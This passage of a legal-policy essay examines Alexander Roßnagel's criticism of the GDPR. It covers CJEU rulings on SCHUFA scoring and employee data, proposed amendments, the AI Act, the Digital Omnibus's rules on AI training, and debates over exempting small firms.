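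The Court confirmed this reading in December 2023 in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA (CJEU 2023). The facts resemble Roßnagel's loan example. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. The HBDI rejected her complaint in June 2020, before Roßnagel took office there, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

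The case also put section 31 of the new German act at risk. It allows companies to use a score only if a scientifically recognised method shows that the data are relevant. It also forbids scores based on addresses alone and limits which unpaid debts may count. The section is close to the kind of rule Roßnagel wants, since it specifies a typical use of data and addresses its risks.

The Wiesbaden judges saw a problem whichever way the Court ruled. If calculating a score was not an automated decision, the opening clause in Article 22 did not apply, and Germany seemed to have no power to enact section 31. If it was, the clause applied, but section 31 regulated only the use of a score, not its calculation.

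The Court treated the score as a decision, which brought it under the opening clause for automated decisions. It did not decide whether section 31 meets the GDPR's conditions, and the law firm Noerr points out in *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* that German courts now had to examine this. The Court did hold that national rules under Article 22 must also respect Article 6, and that member states may not use the opening clause to add their own rules on the balancing of interests under Article 6(1)(f) or to fix its result in advance.

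The CJEU's *Hauptpersonalrat der Lehrerinnen und Lehrer beim Hessischen Kultusministerium* (2023) concerned the much wider opening for employee data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, schools in Hesse streamed lessons to pupils at home. The education ministry required consent from the pupils or their parents but not from the teachers, whose staff committee sued. The ministry relied on a Hessian provision that allowed employers to process employee data where the employment relationship made this necessary.

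Article 88(2) requires national employment rules to include specific measures that protect employees' dignity, interests and fundamental rights. The Court held that a rule without such measures, or one that only restates the GDPR's general conditions, does not qualify as a more specific rule under Article 88. The Hessian provision appeared to do little more than restate those conditions, but the Court left the final assessment to the German judges. According to the law firm Wiggin, a national court must then check whether the provision can serve as a legal basis under another article of the GDPR, for example for a public task.

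This corrects Roßnagel, who in 2018 had cited Article 88 as an opening without specific requirements. He had also expected the old federal rule on employee data, which used a similar necessity test, to keep applying until Germany replaced it, although he called it rudimentary. Yet the result suits his broader argument, because a parliament that uses this opening must now address the particular risks of employment, such as monitoring at work, and cannot simply repeat a general clause.

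### Uniform law or national experiments

Roßnagel faults the GDPR for failing to unify the law and for creating unequal conditions of competition, but he also calls the division of labour between the Union and the member states sensible. He argues that nobody yet knows which rules will suit new technologies, so it would be a mistake to let one institution develop the law alone. In his view, member states should try different approaches, and the EU could adopt the successful ones when it reviews the GDPR under Article 97. In a talk in September 2016, he presented the GDPR's openings for national law as a chance to test new concepts and tools.

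Roßnagel shows that the EU did not deliver the uniform law it promised with the GDPR. He doesn't have to share that goal to make this point, which removes part of the tension. But he also complains on his own account that companies and citizens cannot tell which rule applies, and national experiments would add to that problem.

A more serious difficulty is that the GDPR's openings for national law do not cover most of the risks Roßnagel names. Those risks come mainly from private companies that build profiles, run platforms or sell networked devices. Much of this processing depends on the balancing of interests, which he considers closed to national legislators. Germany could test special rules for data in schools and tax offices, but hardly for advertising profiles.

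Roßnagel found in 2018 that German legislators had used the GDPR's openings for national law almost exclusively to widen powers to process data and to restrict people's rights. In his view, this lowered protection below both the old German act and the GDPR itself. He gives no count and refers to an article by Peter Schaar, a former federal data protection commissioner, for the details. Many of the new state laws were also still drafts at the time. However, section 34 of the new federal act fits his description. It used to set out how people could get an explanation of their score, and now consists mainly of exceptions to the right of access.

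Given this record, uniform law seems more attractive. Voßhoff stressed that equal conditions are valuable in a market of 500 million consumers, and that companies find it convenient to deal mainly with the authority where they have their headquarters. Uniform rules also protect people, because member states that set their own standards can lower them as well as raise them, as Roßnagel's own example of Ireland shows.

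He replies that a shared text does not guarantee uniform law. He expected each country to balance interests according to its own traditions, so that British courts would remain permissive about video surveillance while German courts followed their old statutes on cameras, advertising and credit scoring. Within Germany, results might even differ between court districts, whereas a statute had previously settled the matter nationwide. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, can bind those authorities but not the courts that review their decisions.

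This was a forecast made before the GDPR applied, and he did not compare actual decisions. The Court of Justice can correct such differences, but slowly. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the judgment, the Court's first on Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

Kotschy's proposal avoids much of the conflict. She also thought that the GDPR had unified the law only superficially, but she saw special national rules as a stopgap. She suggested that over the following years the EU should find out where differences between national rules distort competition and write its own detailed rules for those fields. Her first candidate was the use of patient data in medical research, where member states had very different requirements for consent.

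## 2019 to 2026: proposed amendments, AI and the Digital Omnibus

Roßnagel turned his criticism into draft amendments when the GDPR came up for its first review. The vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, commissioned an expert opinion from him and Christian Geminn, a fellow lawyer, which they completed on 26 November 2019. *Evaluation der Datenschutz-Grundverordnung aus Verbrauchersicht* (Roßnagel and Geminn, 2019) proposed 28 changes to the wording. They revised the opinion as an open-access book, *Datenschutz-Grundverordnung verbessern* (Roßnagel and Geminn, 2020), which proposed 33. Their tone is warmer than Roßnagel's in 2016. The foreword praises the GDPR as a great achievement and a model for other countries, but also treats it as a first attempt whose drafters could not have known every practical problem.

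The two authors went through the GDPR article by article and asked how each provision affects consumers. They drew on case law, legal commentaries, reports by data protection authorities, submissions to the review, conferences and conversations. They counted a provision as deficient if it favoured one side without good reason, left a gap that the stronger party could exploit, or was too unclear to apply. They then asked who should fix it, since guidelines from the European Data Protection Board are sometimes enough. This method works well for finding flaws in a text, but it cannot show how often those flaws harm consumers. Taking the consumer's perspective also gives less weight to what the changes would cost companies.

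The authors distinguished flaws that new wording could fix from flaws in the GDPR's concept. They thought the EU could adopt the new wording quickly, because it would leave the basic design alone, but that the conceptual changes would take longer. The conceptual changes include the rules for specific risks that Roßnagel had called for since before the GDPR.

### Five of the proposals

The most detailed proposal concerns Article 22, on automated decisions. Suppose an online shop's software rates a customer as a poor risk, and an employee confirms without checking that the customer must pay in advance. Article 22 probably does not apply, because a person formally took the decision and because a limit on payment methods may not be serious enough. Roßnagel and Geminn would delete the word "solely" and prohibit decisions that a human simply adopts from a machine, unless the customer could comment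 beforehand. They would also extend the article to any impairment of the customer's rights and freedoms, including a higher price or intrusive personalised advertising.

They would also delete the exception for automated decisions that a contract requires, because it lets a company declare automation necessary without the customer's agreement. A customer who complained would be entitled to the main reasons for the decision. The company would have to use a scientifically recognised statistical method, as German law already requires for credit scores.

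The low threshold fits badly with Roßnagel's own critique, because a refused loan and an annoying advertisement would fall under the same prohibition despite their very different risks. The Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment has since achieved part of the aim without an amendment.

The authors want a separate rule on profiling, modelled on the ban on processing sensitive data in Article 9. Profiling would be unlawful unless the legislator had expressly allowed it for a given purpose. The characteristics in a profile would have to be informative for that purpose, and the conclusions would need scientific support. This would address Roßnagel's complaint that the GDPR defines profiling but hardly limits it.

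The third proposal would require manufacturers themselves to design products so that controllers can comply with the GDPR without unreasonable changes, and to supply the information controllers need for their records and for reporting data breaches. Authorities could issue orders and fines, and individuals could sue for damages. The authors took the core of this proposal from the conference of German data protection authorities and added the powers to issue orders. They argue that it is wasteful for thousands of users to separately fix problems that one manufacturer could have prevented.

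A fourth change concerns default settings. Under Article 25(2), these must limit processing to the data necessary for the controller's purpose, but the controller chooses that purpose. A weather app that names advertising as one of its purposes can argue that it needs location tracking on by default. The proposal would require defaults to follow the version of the purpose that uses the least data, judged by what the service needs to function.

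The last of the five proposed amendments would change the exemption for private and family activities. At present, the GDPR applies either fully or not at all. A parent or partner can use powerful surveillance technology at home without falling under it, while someone who posts a group photo on a public website has to meet nearly all of its requirements. The amendment would keep the full exemption only for low risks and apply selected duties, such as data security and liability for damage, where the risk is higher.

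| Proposal | Directed at a specific risk or technology? | Draft wording in the 2020 book? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | Partly: it concerns one function, but covers nearly all its uses | Yes |
| Profiling | Yes | Only for children and for duties to inform |
| Manufacturers' duties | No | Yes |
| Default settings | No | Yes |
| Private and family activities | Yes | No |

The 33 drafted amendments mostly tighten or clarify general provisions, apart from several rules for children. The proposals closest to Roßnagel's critique, on profiling and private surveillance, remain outlines. None of the drafts lists permitted purposes for profiling, although such a list would have been the best test of whether the risk-specific law he wants can be written.

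### The Commission's evaluation of 2020

The Commission published its evaluation on 24 June 2020, a month late. It concluded that the GDPR had met its aims and that more experience would probably solve most of the reported problems. It considered the GDPR's principles technology-neutral and therefore able to cover artificial intelligence, facial recognition and the internet of things, though they might be difficult to apply in some cases.

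Roßnagel and Geminn were disappointed that the Commission had ignored their opinion and many others, and complained that it had not discussed a single proposal for improving the GDPR. This is slightly overstated, since by their own account the Commission promised to examine whether small firms needed relief from keeping records and whether children should be able to consent at the same age everywhere. But it did not take up the criticism that mattered most to Roßnagel and Geminn, that new technologies call the GDPR's principles into question.

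Others shared the Commission's caution. The European Data Protection Board thought it too early to revise the GDPR, and Ireland warned against changes. The Council, however, wanted a broader review and named big data, AI and profiling among the new challenges. Roßnagel and Geminn suspected that the Commission was afraid of endangering a compromise that had taken years to negotiate. In hindsight, people who wanted stronger protection had reason to share that fear, because several of the changes the Commission proposed in 2025 were the opposite of what they wanted.

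### What the AI Act supplies

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, comes much closer to the kind of law Roßnagel had asked for, because it grades duties by risk. It prohibits some practices, such as building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet. It imposes strict duties on high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. Chatbot providers mainly have to make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, and most other systems are subject to few duties. The act applies in stages, with the high-risk duties among the last.

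Several provisions of the AI Act resemble the proposals of 2020. Most duties fall on the provider that develops a system, so the act covers the manufacturers that the GDPR leaves out. The data used to train a high-risk system must be relevant and sufficiently representative. Article 86 lets people demand an explanation of a decision with serious effects if it was based on the output of a high-risk system, even if a human made the decision. This right applies to most of the listed high-risk systems.

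However, the act leaves the GDPR's rules on personal data in place. According to Recital 63, it provides no legal basis for processing such data unless it expressly says otherwise. A bank that wants to train a credit model on its customers' data still needs a legal basis under the GDPR. Advertising profiles are not on the high-risk list, so the platform in Roßnagel's baker comparison can still rely on the balancing of interests.

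Roßnagel discusses this division in his activity report as commissioner, the HBDI's *Vierundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz und Achter Tätigkeitsbericht zur Informationsfreiheit* (2025). He writes that the AI Act regulates AI in detail as a product but does not regulate its use in different fields. This is too sweeping, since the act bans particular uses, classifies many systems by their use and places duties on the organisations that use them. But he is right that a public authority cannot learn from the act whether it may use AI for a given task, or which personal data it may use to train a system.

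He finds the GDPR no more helpful. Its data minimisation principle conflicts with training on large amounts of data, and he considers the rights to correction and deletion impossible to implement in a large language model. The GDPR also lacks necessary permissions. A company may be able to rely on its legitimate interests to train a model, but under Article 6 authorities cannot use this basis when performing their public tasks.

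Roßnagel therefore recommends a Hessian law on AI in public administration. It would expressly allow authorities to train and use AI but require them to anonymise or pseudonymise personal data first. They could use data that identify people only if the system would not otherwise work or the effort would be disproportionate. He also suggests considering a right to have a human review an AI-based decision on request, which already exists in Schleswig-Holstein. A committee majority in the Hessian parliament rejected a bill on the subject from the Greens. Other states have taken up the national experiments that Roßnagel had hoped for. Hamburg passed a law in November 2024, and Baden-Württemberg's government approved a draft in September 2025.

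Technical design can also solve part of the problem. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers questions using documents fetched from a separate database. An authority can correct or delete an entry in that database, although the model may still contain personal data from its training. The HBDI contributed to the guidance on such systems that the German authorities published in October 2025.

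### The Digital Omnibus and AI training

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. Its supporters want to reduce costs and make it clearer when developers may use personal data. They argue that without this clarity, European companies will fall further behind competitors in the United States and China.

The main provision on AI, a new Article 88c, confirms that a company may develop and operate AI on the basis of its legitimate interests, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh them or another law requires consent. The company must limit the data when it selects sources and trains the system, and protect against disclosure of any data that remain in the model. It must also inform people more fully and give them an unconditional right to object.

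A second rule would require developers to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data for training sets and to remove any they find. If removal required disproportionate effort, they could leave the data in the model but would have to prevent their disclosure.

The Commission would also make it easier to use automated decisions. A company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. Roßnagel and Geminn had wanted to delete the contract exception.

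Critics such as noyb, the privacy organisation founded by Max Schrems, object that the proposal would favour a risky technology over ordinary data processing. Article 88c arguably changes less than this suggests. The European Data Protection Board accepted in 2024 that legitimate interests can justify AI training in suitable cases, so the article partly writes existing practice into law.

The German data protection authorities also want the GDPR to change. On 12 December 2025, their conference adopted a joint resolution whose title calls for adjustments for AI and links legal certainty with innovation. Roßnagel's report cites the Commission's proposal and the laws of the German states as evidence that AI needs specific rules. He adds that Article 88c would apply only to private bodies, so Hesse would still need its own law.

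Before the GDPR, Roßnagel argued that a rule must deal with the particular risks of a technology, and that naming the technology is not enough. Article 88c only partly meets this standard, though the assessment that follows is an inference from his argument and not his own verdict.

The duty to protect data left in a model passes the test because it addresses a risk that a customer list does not pose. The permission itself fails because it covers a spam filter and a system that ranks job applicants in the same words, and leaves the difference between them to the balancing of interests. The right to object is also weaker in practice, since people rarely know that a developer has copied their data from the internet, and removing the data after training is difficult.

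Roßnagel does not oppose easing the rules in itself. His recommendations for Hesse would also allow more processing than the current law, and he welcomed a September 2025 judgment in which the Court of Justice made it easier to treat data as anonymous. He thinks this considerably helps AI development and research. His argument therefore supports an AI-specific permission if the legislator also decides which uses are acceptable and on what conditions, but Article 88c does this only in part.

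EU governments agreed their position on the Omnibus on 21 October 2026. The provisions described here come from the Commission's original proposal, and they can become law only if the Council and the European Parliament adopt the same text.

### Does the baker need an exemption?

Germany's governing coalition wants to go further and exempt small and medium-sized firms from the GDPR. Its 2025 coalition agreement already included this aim, along with an exemption for low-risk processing such as craftsmen's customer lists. In July 2026 the coalition presented a plan to exempt the firms. Supporters can point out that such firms seldom have a legal department and may spend more on paperwork than their use of data justifies.

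Roßnagel agrees with much of this diagnosis. In the activity report he calls it harmful bureaucracy to give amateur clubs or craftsmen the same duties to document and protect data as global corporations. He also blames technology-neutral rules for much of the legal uncertainty. Cautious people then do more than the law requires because they can't tell how much is enough.

He makes the same point about private individuals. One person complained to his office about a relative who had posted a photo of a tattoo with portraits of the complainant and a dead family member. Where the exemption for private activities does not apply, someone who posts such a picture has largely the same duties as an international company.

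Even so, the baker comparison does not support an exemption based on size. This is also an inference, though a fairly direct one. The baker deserves lighter duties because a customer list poses little risk, but the number of employees is a poor measure of risk. Clearview AI, a small American company, collected billions of facial images from the internet. A size-based exemption could free such a company from duties that would still apply in full to a large bakery chain with a harmless customer list.

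An exemption for small and medium-sized companies would also cover almost every company in Germany, 99.3 per cent according to the HBDI. A complete exemption would face a legal obstacle in Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees everyone access to their data and supervision by an independent authority, and makes no exception for small companies.

Roßnagel warns against relief that doesn't reduce firms' work in practice. If a firm no longer needs a data protection officer but keeps all its other duties, it loses the person who knows how to fulfil them. This objection applies to piecemeal relief. A full exemption would reduce the firm's work, but its customers could no longer use the GDPR to find out what data it holds about them or have the data deleted.

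Two of the Commission's own proposals, which both take risk into account, would suit the baker better. In May 2025 it proposed to exempt companies with fewer than 750 employees from keeping records of their processing unless it is likely to create a high risk. The Digital Omnibus would also free businesses of any size from the duty to inform customers in simple relationships, such as between a craftsman and a client, if the business uses little data and the customer can be expected to know the essentials. This exemption would not apply if the business passed the data on or the processing was likely to create a high risk.

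Trade associations can also make the general rules more specific through codes of conduct, which a data protection authority must approve. Kotschy had little faith in such codes, but Roßnagel considers them an excellent way to reduce bureaucracy. In December 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave them more weight by holding that the credit agencies' code on storage periods generally strikes a fair balance and can guide the balancing of interests. A bakers' association could write a similar code for customer lists, although industries that write their own rules have an interest in making them lenient.

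Another option is to move part of the work to manufacturers, as Roßnagel and Geminn had proposed. The German authorities called for this in a second joint resolution of 12 December 2025, on manufacturers' responsibility. In his own report, Roßnagel argues that manufacturers know their systems best and could save millions of users work, for example by supplying templates for the records that controllers must keep.

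Roßnagel's dealings with Microsoft show why a manufacturer's duty matters to small firms. In November 2022 the German authorities found that customers could not prove, on the basis of Microsoft's standard contract, that they were using its Microsoft 365 office software lawfully. Roßnagel negotiated with the company from July 2024 to November 2025. Microsoft changed its contract terms for public bodies and gave customers more information. He concluded that organisations in Hesse could use the software lawfully if they followed his recommendations, though he had not tested the individual services technically. The case only partly illustrates a manufacturer's duty, because Microsoft also processes its customers' data and already has obligations under the GDPR. But the negotiations took a public authority 16 months, and a small firm could not have secured such changes alone.
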